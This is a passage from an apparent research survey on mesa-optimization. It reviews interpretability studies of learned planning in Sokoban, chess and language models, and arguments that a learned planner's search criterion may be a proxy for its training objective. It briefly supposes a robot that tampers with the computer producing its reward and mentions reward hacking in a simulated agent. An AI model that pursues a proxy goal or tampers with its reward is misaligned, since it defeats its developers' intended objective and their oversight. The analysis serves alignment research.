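The theorems also concern agents that accept many different goals. A robot rewarded in training only for deliveries to the bay isn't such an agent, however much the layouts vary. Richens and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt, who showed that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it adapts to a sufficiently wide range of changes there. The earlier result is closer to the warehouse robot's situation, but it too concerns what the agent knows and doesn't establish how the agent chooses.

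These results do make a planner somewhat easier for training to find. If varied, multi-step tasks force the network to learn how its environment behaves, part of the planner is already built. How much remains depends on the form of that knowledge. If the network has a world model it can query for the result of an action, such as pushing a door, it needs only a way to propose plans and compare their predicted outcomes. If the same information is scattered across thousands of stored responses, the network would first have to turn it into predictions that a search could use.

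## Evidence of planning inside trained networks

The theorems about world models do not establish whether a network uses its knowledge to plan. To find out, researchers have to examine the network's internal activity while it runs. The most detailed work is on networks that play a box-pushing puzzle, and researchers have done related studies of a chess network and of language models.

Finding a planner in a trained network would support the claims that networks can contain planners and that training can produce them. The rest of the argument needs evidence that variety among the training instances produced the planner, and that the planner ranks its plans by a criterion that can differ from the base objective.

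### Three tests for an internal plan

A network that relies on heuristics can also solve puzzles, so success alone is weak evidence. Researchers look for three further signs:

- They can read the plan from the network's internal state before the network carries it out.
- When they alter the plan inside the network, its behaviour changes to match.
- The network does better when it gets more computation before it acts.

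The usual tool for the first test is a linear probe. While a network runs, its units produce numbers called activations. A probe uses a weighted sum of some of these numbers to predict a fact, such as which way the warehouse robot will turn at a certain junction. Researchers fit the weights on one set of runs and check the predictions on another. If the probe can predict a turn forty moves ahead, the network already contains information about that turn.

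But the network might not be using the information that a probe finds in its activations. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, though the task requires no planning. In the second test, researchers therefore change the activations so that the probe reads a different plan, then check whether the network follows it.

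A network that passes both tests has a plan that guides its behaviour, but it may not have compared that plan with any others. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes a plan, a sequence of future actions, from search, which compares several whole or partial plans and selects the best. The third test doesn't show whether the network searches either, because a network could also use extra time to improve a single plan by rules of thumb.

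### Sokoban and the number of training levels

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one move can make the level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network called a DRC by reinforcement learning, without giving it a world model or a search procedure. They used levels with four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid. The network's internal state is also a grid, with a set of activations for every square of the board, and each square's update depends mainly on the squares next to it. The main version has three layers and runs them three times per move. The researchers compared it with other networks on levels that none of the networks had trained on.

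| Network | Built-in planning structure | New levels solved after a billion training steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | None | 99% |
| ResNet (a deep image network) | None | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates future moves | 84% |
| Recurrent network without a grid layout | None | 74% |
| ATreeC, a relative of TreeQN | Search tree | 57% |
| VIN | Repeated value calculation | 56% |

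A built-in planner was not necessary here, and the three networks that had one did worse than most of the others. The DRC's layout still helps a great deal because its grid-shaped state suits a grid-shaped puzzle. The recurrent network without that layout solved far fewer levels.

Guez and colleagues also trained networks on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels, which is the closest any of these Sokoban studies comes to testing the effect of variety. With 10,000 training levels, the main DRC's success rate was 6.5 percentage points higher on those levels than on new ones. The gap was 33.5 points for a smaller DRC with one layer that ran once per move. The larger network had more room to memorize levels but relied on memorization less. Its performance also fell less on levels with seven boxes, by 3.5% compared with 18.5% for the smaller network.

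Networks trained on only 1,000 levels did worse even on those levels. This fits poorly with the bit-counting model of Hubinger and colleagues, in which stored responses should do well when there are fewer instances, because each one gets more training. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large set includes enough easy levels to lead the network gradually to harder ones. Variety seems to have helped the networks learn at all, so it is hard to tell whether it also made them more likely to learn to plan.

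They then tested whether extra thinking time helped by making trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This raised the DRC's success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5% but didn't help the recurrent network without a grid layout.

All of these tests are behavioural. Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by its effects, arguing that a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly might count as a planner whatever its mechanism. Their experiment therefore links training on varied levels to better performance on new levels, but it does not show what the networks were computing internally.

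### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC on the largest set of levels and examined its internals. They guessed that its plan might record, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either entry can also be "never".

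The simplest probes used only one layer's 32 activations for the square in question. They did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had already computed much of what it was going to do. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares barely improved the predictions, so the network apparently stores each piece of the plan at the matching position in its internal grid.

The researchers drew the predicted pushes on the board as arrows, which formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over the first few moves, these routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often for several boxes at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to a parallel two-way search. Searching from both ends can save a lot of work. On an open floor, a search that spreads evenly from one end may cover 841 squares to find a target 20 squares away, while two searches that meet in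 the middle cover about 442 in total.

In some levels, the arrows first traced a shorter route that was blocked, then shifted to a longer one that worked. This looks like evaluation, but the evidence consists of selected examples, and Bush and colleagues describe it as qualitative.

Their test of whether the plan guides behaviour was more systematic. They designed levels with a short route and a long route to the same result, and the network normally took the short one. In 200 levels the routes were for the player, and in another 200 they were for a box, with rotations and reflections included in both counts. The researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted a success if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made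 changes of similar size using random probes.

| Layer altered | Player takes the long way | Same, random probe | Box takes the long way | Same, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random probes varied widely, but the real probes did better in every case. The network also appeared to form a new plan along the long route rather than find that route by chance.

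These levels were easy and handmade. Taufeeque and colleagues used hard levels in their 2024 study and altered the activations more precisely. Their probe for box movements predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. Changing the predicted direction of a push changed the actual direction 49% of the time. Some failures occurred because the new push would have left a box stuck, and the network avoided it. When the researchers counted a success if any of the three other directions worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. The equivalent figure for the player's movements was 21%, so the plan seems to be mainly about the boxes.

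### What the network does with extra time

Bush and colleagues made their network stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers. The probes' predictions of its later moves became steadily more accurate, as they should if the network was improving its plan. The researchers also examined the network after every million steps of early training and found that it began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could read its plan well.

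The 2024 study found that extra time mostly prevents early mistakes. Six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. In the levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too soon when it ran without them.

The network also gains computing time on its own by sometimes walking in a small loop without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these loops, most of which began within the first five steps of a level. The network's plans were worse than usual when a loop began and improved about 60% faster during the loop. Making the network stand still for the first six steps of a level removed about three-quarters of the early loops.

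In another version of the game, they added a "do nothing" action with a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller they made this penalty, the more the network stood still instead of walking in loops, while the total time it spent on the two stayed roughly constant. The change also reduced the share of levels solved from 70% to 60%. Still, training seems to have produced the delays because they give the network time to plan. As with reasoning models, the limit on computation that Vendrov stressed applies to each step, so the network can compute more by taking more moves.

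### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a second study from the same group, gives the fullest account of the mechanism. The researchers inspected all 96 channels of a DRC, each of which is a map of the board with one number per square, and labelled 59 of them path channels. In a path channel for "right", a high number on a square generally means that a box on that square will go right. The plan is therefore visible in individual channels, without a probe.

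They tested these labels by erasing what the channels carried over from one step to the next. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the success rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%.

The network builds its routes with four operations:

1. Boxes and targets each start short pieces of route on nearby squares.
2. The network extends each piece one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. It extends straight ahead more strongly than around corners.
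3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop the extension and can spread back along a piece of route and weaken it.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

In one level, the network grew a route backward from a target. The route went straight at a junction, turned at a wall and reached a dead end. The negative number at the dead end spread back to the junction, and the other branch then grew and connected to the box. When the researchers made the number at the dead end positive, the network kept the bad branch and drew its route through the wall.

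In another level, a box had two equally good routes, and both were visible inside the network at first. One was slightly stronger and soon eliminated the other. When the researchers removed the connections responsible, both routes remained.

Extending a route by one square means predicting where a push will move the box, so the second operation contains part of a world model. The network uses the same parameters for this at every square and on every run through the layers, so it doesn't need a separate set for each step.

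The pattern of suppression between rival directions also appeared early in training, within the first 19 million of 2 billion steps, and the researchers found similar structures in four other networks they trained independently. A planner therefore does not seem to have been especially hard to learn for Sokoban with this network design.

However, the planner works only over limited distances. In the 2024 study, the researchers replaced the DRC's output stage so that it could play on larger boards. It solved some levels with three to four times as much area and as many boxes as its training levels, but failed simple zigzag mazes larger than 15 × 15 however much time it had to compute. According to the 2025 study, this is probably because the numbers representing a route fade as the route gets longer. Multiplying certain weights by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 × 25. The procedure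 is general, but training had tuned it to the distances on a small board.

### Whether it compares plans or follows heuristics

The two studies by this group disagree about whether the network searches. In 2024, the group concluded with low confidence that it does not. They had failed to train a probe to read the value of each plan, and had found no sign that the network considers several plans at once. The thinking time a level needed was also unrelated to the number of positions that A* examines in it. They thought the network might instead be using heuristics to refine one plan.

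The competing routes in the 2025 study are evidence against part of this conclusion. The routes compete square by square, so the network may not represent the value of a whole plan as a single number, which could explain why the probe failed. The comparison with A* is weak evidence in any case, because a two-way search would examine different positions from those A* examines.

Calling the whole mechanism heuristics seems too quick, even though "extend the route straight ahead" and "let the stronger direction win" are simple local rules. A* also consists of simple rules, and the network's rules together work out routes for layouts it has never encountered. A stronger objection is that the network doesn't score complete plans and pick the best, so it fits Vendrov's narrow definition of search poorly. It also doesn't fit Wentworth's definition well, because that requires a procedure that accepts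 many different goals, and this one only takes boxes to targets.

Taufeeque and colleagues also can't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. Heuristics may well be responsible for these choices.

The same study makes the strongest claim about a search criterion. In this version of the game, each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a planner that ranked routes by expected reward would score long ones lower. The numbers in the path channels are not reduced for longer routes. The network usually chooses short routes only because they take less time to connect a box to a target, and the first route to connect suppresses the rest.

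To test this, the researchers gave the network a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They wrote both routes into its internal state, stopping each one two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, which would incur at least 0.6 more in step penalties. When they stopped the longer route three squares short and kept the shorter one at two, the network chose the shorter route. Its choice depended on how soon and how strongly a route connected.

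Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer and that the difference between its learned value function and the training reward is harmless. The experiment shows that the network ranks routes by something other than reward, but the difference appeared only after the researchers wrote half-finished routes into the network. In ordinary levels, the route that connects first is usually the shortest.

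They also probably did not find a separate criterion. The same numbers represent a route and determine whether the network chooses it over others, so the planner has no distinct part that someone could replace to give it another goal. The network has an output that estimates future reward, but by design this output only guides training and is not used to choose moves.

These studies also don't show what caused the planning. Both groups trained their main networks on the full set of 900,000 levels. Bush and colleagues leave the role of the environment and the network's design to future work, and say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. But they found evidence of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban and in a DRC that plays a simple version of Pac-Man, so the result doesn't depend entirely on one network or one game.

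### Look-ahead in a chess network

The network in a chess program like AlphaZero plays well even without the hand-written search, perhaps partly because it does some looking ahead itself. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in the network of Leela Chess Zero, a similar open-source program.

The researchers chose tactical puzzles that have one best line of play and are hard to judge without considering later moves. They then used activation patching, which replaces some of the activations from one run of the network with those from another and measures how much the output changes. Replacing activations at the squares to which pieces would move later in the correct line had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move. The network therefore represents some future moves and uses them. A probe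 and a test that disabled individual parts of the network gave further evidence.

Jenner and colleagues claim that the network looks ahead, but not that it searches, because they followed only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several. They don't know what algorithm produces the look-ahead. They selected positions where look-ahead was especially likely, and it is unclear how look-ahead combines with heuristics in ordinary positions. They also note that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

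A later paper, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), repeated the original study's analyses on puzzles where Leela's network finds the correct solution but then loses it, to test whether look-ahead fails in these cases or works normally and is then overridden. The paper's subtitle, "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead", gives the second explanation. If that is right, a network can contain working look-ahead and still choose its move by habit, so finding look-ahead in a network doesn't establish how much of the behaviour it controls. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) also builds on the original study, examining how chess networks represent and manipulate information about future positions.

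Chess positions vary enormously, but the original study examined an already trained network and did not compare it with others trained on less varied games. It therefore doesn't show that variety caused the look-ahead. The study also didn't locate a search criterion, which would have been difficult because a criterion ranks alternatives and the researchers followed a single line of moves.

### A language model that picks its rhyme early

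A language model could plan ahead even though it produces text one token at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by the company. In one test, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Its second line ended in "rabbit".

The model planned its rhyme before writing the second line, rather than looking for one at the end. The researchers found an internal feature for "rabbit", a pattern of activity that represents the word. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that this feature was already present at the break between the two lines. When the researchers altered the planned word, the model ended the line differently and also changed the words leading up to the ending.

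Hanna and Ameisen consider this change in the earlier words essential to planning. They divide planning in a language model into forward and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. Suppose a model is writing "The capital of Texas is Austin". It may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from naming the city. But it would write "is" whether or not it knew the answer, so this would not be backward planning.

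### Planning in larger and smaller language models

Hanna and Ameisen tested for both parts in five open Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest task, a model continues "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the model has to represent the word that follows the article to choose between "a" and "an".

All five models did well when the right article was "a", the more common one. Performance on "an" improved with size. The two smallest models never chose it, and only the largest chose it in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The researchers found features for the planned word, such as "accountant", even in models that did poorly. Switching these features off reduced correct uses of "an". Multiplying their activity by five in cases the model had got wrong made it choose "an" correctly much more often. Neither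 change had much effect on "a", which the model can produce by default.

The effect of the "accountant" feature on "an" depends mostly on intermediate features for choosing an article, rather than on a stored association between the two words. When the researchers boosted the "accountant" feature while holding the model's other features fixed, most of the benefit disappeared. The model may instead treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but this explanation is less plausible for phrases such as "there is 1", which the models also planned for.

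Couplets gave weaker evidence of planning. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, but it usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, it retrieved the required sound from the end of the first line and found a word to match. However, changing the features for that sound led the larger models to use the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which shows forward planning.

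To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from lines written while the model was steered towards a new rhyme, and from the original lines. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme again as it completed each line. It produced that rhyme about equally often in both sets, so the steered lines didn't lead up to it any better than the originals. They did find some features that set up short phrases, such as "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets, and this is closer to very short look-ahead than to planning a line.

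*Where's the Plan?* (2026) also suggests that language models contain information about a plan more often than they use it. In all three model families it examined, probes could read planning information at the line break more easily in larger models. Patching showed that this information affected the output only in models of particular sizes and designs, so strong probe results did not always mean that a model used the information. The rabbit example may therefore not be typical.

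Planning seems to increase with model size within Qwen-3, but 14 billion parameters is small compared with leading models, so the result for couplets may not hold for them. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so models acquire it only after exhausting simpler ways of reducing their loss. Ordinary training on text also creates little pressure to plan. If a model would have written "a" where "an" belongs, training supplies the correct "an" before the model predicts the next word. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs might create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

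They compared models of different sizes, not models trained on more or less varied text, so the study can't show that variety causes planning. Their explanation even partly conflicts with that idea. They think models first learn to plan for cases that are common and matter most to the loss, and they found separate mechanisms for articles and couplets. That looks more like a collection of specialised skills than a single planner that developed because the network couldn't store every case.

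These studies also didn't locate a general search criterion. A feature for "rabbit" represents one intended word, and a feature for a sound limits which words can be used, but neither ranks possible lines. The need to rhyme comes from the prompt, so even if it counts as a criterion for that line, the criterion could be quite different for the next request.

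## Why the search criterion is a proxy

According to the fifth step of the argument, a planner that arises in training will tend to rank plans by something that correlates with the base objective on the training instances but differs from it. For example, the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed picked the first route to connect a box to a target, even though the training reward penalized every step. Nobody chose that rule for the network.

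Training can produce a proxy because it evaluates only behaviour. A proxy is likely, however, only if training also has some reason to favour it. Hubinger and colleagues offer three reasons: a proxy can take less computation, have a shorter description and be useful earlier in training.

### What training leaves open

In the two-line formula from the background section, the search criterion S affects the score on the base objective B only through the policy. If a change to S doesn't alter any choice on the training instances, it doesn't affect training performance, so performance differences can't lead training to make or reverse the change.

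Some of these changes, such as doubling every plan's score, are harmless because they don't alter the ranking. But the training reward depends only on which plan ranks first. Suppose the warehouse robot compares four routes each morning. Six of the 24 possible rankings put the best route first. All six lead to the same delivery and the same reward, so a criterion can be badly wrong about the other three routes without reducing the robot's reward in training.

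Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. The base objective is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An alternative objective is 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise. On the training mazes, the two are equal for every path. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the network might reliably go to the blue door, reliably go to the red objects, or fail to do anything sensible. We can't tell from the training mazes which it will do.

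They call this unidentifiability, and conclude that most planners that do well in training must have a proxy, because only one criterion is the base objective and many others agree with it throughout training. Like Wentworth's counting argument for planners, this assumes that training picks at random, which it doesn't. "Reach a door until the end of the year, then reach a window" also fits the training mazes perfectly, and nobody expects a network to learn it. Counting shows how many criteria fit the data, but which one a network learns depends on the kinds that training favours. Developers can also reduce the number that fit by varying the training environments, for example by painting some doors blue.

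Their other example is harder to fix this way. In the training environment, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The base objective depends only on the lamp. A planner that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight will both press the button as often as they can, so they get the same reward.

Anyone who read the training data could work out that the reward is for the lamp, because it arrives when the lamp lights up, ten seconds after the press. But a training procedure that selects networks by their behavior does not use this information, because the two planners behave identically. Training may therefore fail to give the planner the base objective even when the data are sufficient to identify it.

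### A proxy can be cheaper to compute

To rank plans by the base objective, a planner has to work out at run time how each plan would affect that objective. The warehouse robot's base objective is the expected number of undamaged deliveries over the whole shift, so fully evaluating a route would mean accounting for battery charge, traffic and the parcels still to come. The length of the route is much easier to calculate. If short routes reliably lead to more deliveries, training can build a preference for them into the search criterion, and the robot never has to work out why they are good. Hubinger and colleagues call this pre-computation, because training has done part of the planner's reasoning in advance. The planner can use the computation it saves to compare more plans.

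A made-up example shows how good the proxy has to be. Suppose the planner has 1,000 units of computation for each decision. It can rank 10 plans with an accurate scorer that takes 100 units per plan, or 1,000 plans with a proxy scorer that takes 1 unit per plan. Suppose also that the true values of plans are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations above the average plan.

The best of n such plans has an expected value of roughly

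m(n) = (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

This approximation comes from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. It gives 1.54 for 10 plans and 3.24 for 1,000. The accurate scorer always picks the best of its 10 plans, so its choice is worth 1.54 on average. The proxy scorer's choice averages 3.24 on the proxy's own scale. If the proxy and the true value are jointly normal with correlation r, the true value of that choice averages 3.24r. The proxy therefore does better when

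3.24r > 1.54, or r > 0.48 approximately

A proxy with a correlation of only 0.48 accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the plans' true values.

The proxy does better than the accurate scorer even though it rarely finds the best plan. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains that when there are many candidates, the one that ranks first on one measure rarely ranks first on another, even if the two measures are closely related. With a correlation of 0.6, the proxy's choice is worth 1.95 on average, while the best of the 1,000 plans is worth 3.24. But the accurate scorer examines only 10 plans, so it would probably miss the best one too.

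The result depends heavily on how much computation the planner has:

| Units of computation | Plans ranked by the accurate scorer | Plans ranked by the proxy | Correlation the proxy needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 200 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.48 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.74 |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 10 million | 0.83 |

Looking at more plans brings diminishing returns, so a planner with plenty of computation gains less from a scorer that takes little compute and loses more from the scorer's mistakes. If this is right, training favours a low-compute proxy less strongly the longer a model can reason at run time.

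A planner could also use both scorers. Suppose it uses 500 units to rank 500 plans by the proxy, then the other 500 to score the top five accurately and choose among them by the base objective. With a correlation of 0.6, the chosen plan is worth about 2.5, which is better than either scorer achieves alone. The computation needed for accurate evaluation is therefore a good reason to expect proxies somewhere in a planner, but a weaker reason to expect one as its final criterion. The combined planner does need more machinery, though, and training has to find all of it.

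### An experiment with limited planners

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tests whether a planner can serve its designer better by pursuing something other than the designer's goal. In the experiment, a simulated bird lives on a 3 × 3 grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

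The bird plans by looking a fixed number of moves ahead and choosing the action with the highest predicted internal reward. This reward is a weighted sum of a term for eating a worm and a term for novelty. The novelty term is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The researchers searched for the weights that made the bird eat the most worms. This is a small example of the two-line formula, since the outer search scored the weights only by worms eaten, while the planner maximized its internal reward.

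From some positions, the bird has to look eight moves ahead to foresee eating. A bird that could look that far did best with a reward for worms alone. A bird that didn't look ahead at all moved at random, so its internal reward made no difference. For birds between these extremes, adding a reward for novelty helped a lot, in some cases as much as looking two moves further ahead.

In another experiment, the bird could look as far ahead as it liked but couldn't see a worm until it was on top of it. It also had no memory of which corridors it had already checked. These are the results, converted from worms per step:

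| Planner | Average steps per worm |
|---|---|
| Internal reward for worms only | About 116,000 |
| Random moves | About 167 |
| Best mix of worms and novelty | About 13 |
| Worms only, with a memory of where it has looked | About 9 |

The best mix gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and worms a weight of 0.147. A planner that ranked its plans mostly by novelty ate thousands of times as many worms as one that ranked them by worms, because novelty made up for what the bird couldn't see or remember.

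This is good evidence that selecting planners by their results can favour a proxy, both because the proxy is easy to calculate and because it can stand in for consequences the planner can't predict. The experiment differs from training a network, though, because people wrote the planner and gave the search only two ingredients. Sorg and colleagues also conjecture that an agent without limits gains nothing from a separate internal reward, which agrees with the table of correlations above.

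More computation should therefore weaken the pressure towards a proxy, but a more complex environment should strengthen it. Hubinger and colleagues argue that in a complex environment, pre-computation saves more work and there are more proxies to choose from. But a proxy must keep a fairly stable causal link to the base objective, and variety in the environment can break that link. For example, training would eliminate the proxy "take the shortest route" in warehouses where that route often runs through a crowded packing area.

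One way to avoid planners is to penalize a network for the time it takes, which should favour heuristics over search. But if training produces a planner anyway, the penalty should also favour a search criterion that is quick to compute, even if it leads to somewhat worse results. Hubinger and colleagues therefore call the penalty a double-edged sword.

### Simpler criteria and earlier ones

A proxy may also be easier to encode. There are many proxies and only one base objective, so Hubinger and colleagues expect that in most cases several proxies will be simpler than it. For example, the robot can detect a green floor almost directly from its camera, but to recognise a loading bay it needs some account of what makes a place a loading bay, whatever its colour.

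If the shortest description of the base objective takes 20 bits, there are about a million shorter bit strings. Nearly all of them would make useless criteria, and training would reject them. But if training favours short descriptions, a single shorter one that works on the training instances is enough to displace the base objective. The number of shorter candidates doubles with each extra bit, so the problem should be worse for complicated objectives and may not arise for simple ones. In chess, for example, "win the game" is about as short as any criterion that leads to good play.

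How much simplicity matters also depends on what else the network has learned. Suppose its world model already represents loading bays, because it has to predict where parcels leave the building. The criterion then only needs to refer to that part of the model. Picking out one of 1,024 quantities in a world model takes 10 bits, whether the quantity is the colour of the floor or the presence of a bay, so a "green floor" criterion would be hardly any shorter than a "loading bay" one. The theorems of Richens and colleagues give some reason to expect capable general agents to have the knowledge this requires.

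The remaining reason is the order in which the planner's parts develop. Gradient descent improves each part of a network given the state of the others, so parts that depend on few others tend to develop first. A planner that heads for green floor has to predict how its moves will get it there. A planner that pursues deliveries also needs a model of how being on green floor relates to delivering a parcel, if it uses the same prediction to reach the bay. This extra model is useless until the prediction works. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that a planner may first become good at pursuing proxies and only later, if at all, come to pursue the base objective. They call this argument informal, and it assumes that the planner's computation divides neatly into such parts.

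Whether later training corrects the proxy depends on how well the proxy performs. A preference for short routes will sometimes make the robot miss a delivery, and training can use each miss to correct the preference. A preference for green floor causes no missed deliveries as long as every bay is green. Proxies are therefore most likely to last when their faults don't show up in training.

### The example of evolution

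Evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how successfully they pass on their genes, including through relatives. It produced humans, who can plan, but they don't usually rank their plans by how many copies of their genes will result. They care about food, company and avoiding pain, and some decide not to have children.

Hubinger and colleagues use this case to illustrate how a proxy can require less computation and a shorter description than the true objective. A child who cared only about spreading her genes would have to work out that stubbing her toe might slightly reduce her chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who feels pain can learn to avoid stubbing her toe without that calculation. Pain is also easy to specify because it is closely tied to signals from the body. Early humans could not observe DNA or discover how their actions affected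 their genetic fitness, so a brain that pursued fitness directly would have needed an inborn model of both.

Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison only "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. As noted with Vendrov's objection, everything inborn has to be encoded in the genome, which has limited capacity, and gradient descent has no such bottleneck. The pressure to keep goals short should therefore be weaker in a trained network than in evolution.

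Planners also differ in what they can learn about the process that produced them. Early humans learned nothing about genes from what they saw or heard. A language model may have read a great deal about how developers train language models and what they reward, so it wouldn't need a built-in description of its base objective.

The bird experiment involved no genome; the researchers set the two weights directly, and a proxy still performed best. A narrow channel such as the genome may make proxies more likely, but a planner's limited foresight seems to be enough to favor them. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues explicitly link this to evolution by asking which reward functions would bring an animal evolutionary success across a range of environments.

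Evolution is most convincing as a counterexample to the claim that selecting for some quantity must produce a planner that pursues that quantity. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but people don't pursue fitness itself. It is much weaker evidence about how often gradient descent would produce a proxy, since it is one case of a very different process.

### Criteria that match the base objective

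The case for a proxy is weaker when a planner gets enough training on sufficiently diverse tasks. Hubinger and colleagues think it plausible that such a planner will eventually have to represent the base objective in full. Whether its search criterion is still a proxy then depends on where in the planner that representation ends up.

The base objective might itself become the search criterion. Whenever the existing criterion leads to a worse result than the base objective would have, training tends to adjust it, and with enough such cases the two could converge. Such a planner doesn't spend run time working out what to pursue, so limits on computation favour it over one that has to learn about the objective as it runs. Its disadvantage is that its parameters must contain a complete description of the objective.

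Even a search criterion that exactly matched the base objective would carry over any flaws in that objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means to something else. Developers who reward the warehouse robot for short routes have done the pre-computation themselves, and a planner that matched their reward would treat short routes as an end.

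The representation could instead be part of the world model, with a criterion that points to it. Suppose the robot's criterion is "parcels where the staff of this warehouse collect them", and its world model records where that is. In a new building with a grey bay, the robot could learn the location from signs or from watching people, and its ranking of plans would change. The criterion improves as the world model does, without further training. It can also be short, because the robot can learn the details from its environment.

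This would be a good solution to the green-floor problem, but it has three difficulties. Training can't produce a useful pointer until the model has a concept for it to point to. The pointer may end up pointing to the wrong concept, since "where the staff collect parcels" and "green floor" still pick out the same places in training. And a concept can change as the model learns. If the robot discovers that staff collect some parcels only to throw them away, its old concept splits in two, and nothing in its training determined which half the criterion should follow. Hubinger and colleagues add that a planner with a model of the base objective might pursue that objective only as a means to another end. The next section covers this form of divergence.

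Developers can also train the criterion directly, as they do with the reward predictors in TD-MPC and MuZero. A wrong prediction then counts as an error even when it would have led to the right action. This solves the problem of the button and the lamp, because the predicted reward has to be low at the moment of the press and high ten seconds later, which ties the reward to the lamp rather than the button. Pressing the button still correctly raises the value estimate, because it makes later reward likely.

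Direct training doesn't solve the problem of the red doors, because "red" predicts the reward in those mazes as accurately as "door" does. Hubinger and colleagues accept that the training data still don't determine what the predictor will do in new conditions.

*Value Internalization* (2024) reports simulations of a related design. Feedback from a caregiver trains a model of social reward inside the agent, which supplies the reward once the caregiver has gone. Agents with the model kept the behaviour they had learned and applied it to tasks outside their training. But when the model had only partly captured the caregiver's feedback, the result resembled reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. A learned scorer can therefore generalize well, but a planner may exploit any gap between the scorer and the real reward.

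All of this requires developers to build in a scorer and train it separately. If a planner arises on its own inside a network, developers may not know which part does the scoring, so they can't fit that part to the rewards.

### Whether reward itself becomes the goal

In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that the training program computes and uses to update the network. A parcel-delivery robot's search criterion could in principle be that number. The robot would then tamper with the computer that produces the number if tampering scored higher than delivering parcels.

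Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that training is unlikely to produce a reward optimizer, which he defines as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. Such an agent doesn't have to search or represent reward explicitly. Turner argues that reward, through the training update, makes some actions more likely in some situations and so shapes the computations that produce them. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens whatever led it to notice the rubbish, pick it up and drop it in. Unless the robot was already choosing its actions by their expected reward, the update doesn't train it to pursue reward.

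He compares this with a robot that happens to work in a blue room. Few people would expect it to learn to put rubbish away to keep the wall blue, and he sees no better reason to expect it to do so to get reward. He also considers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, and replies that it selects equally for everything that always goes with reward. If the agent gets a reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

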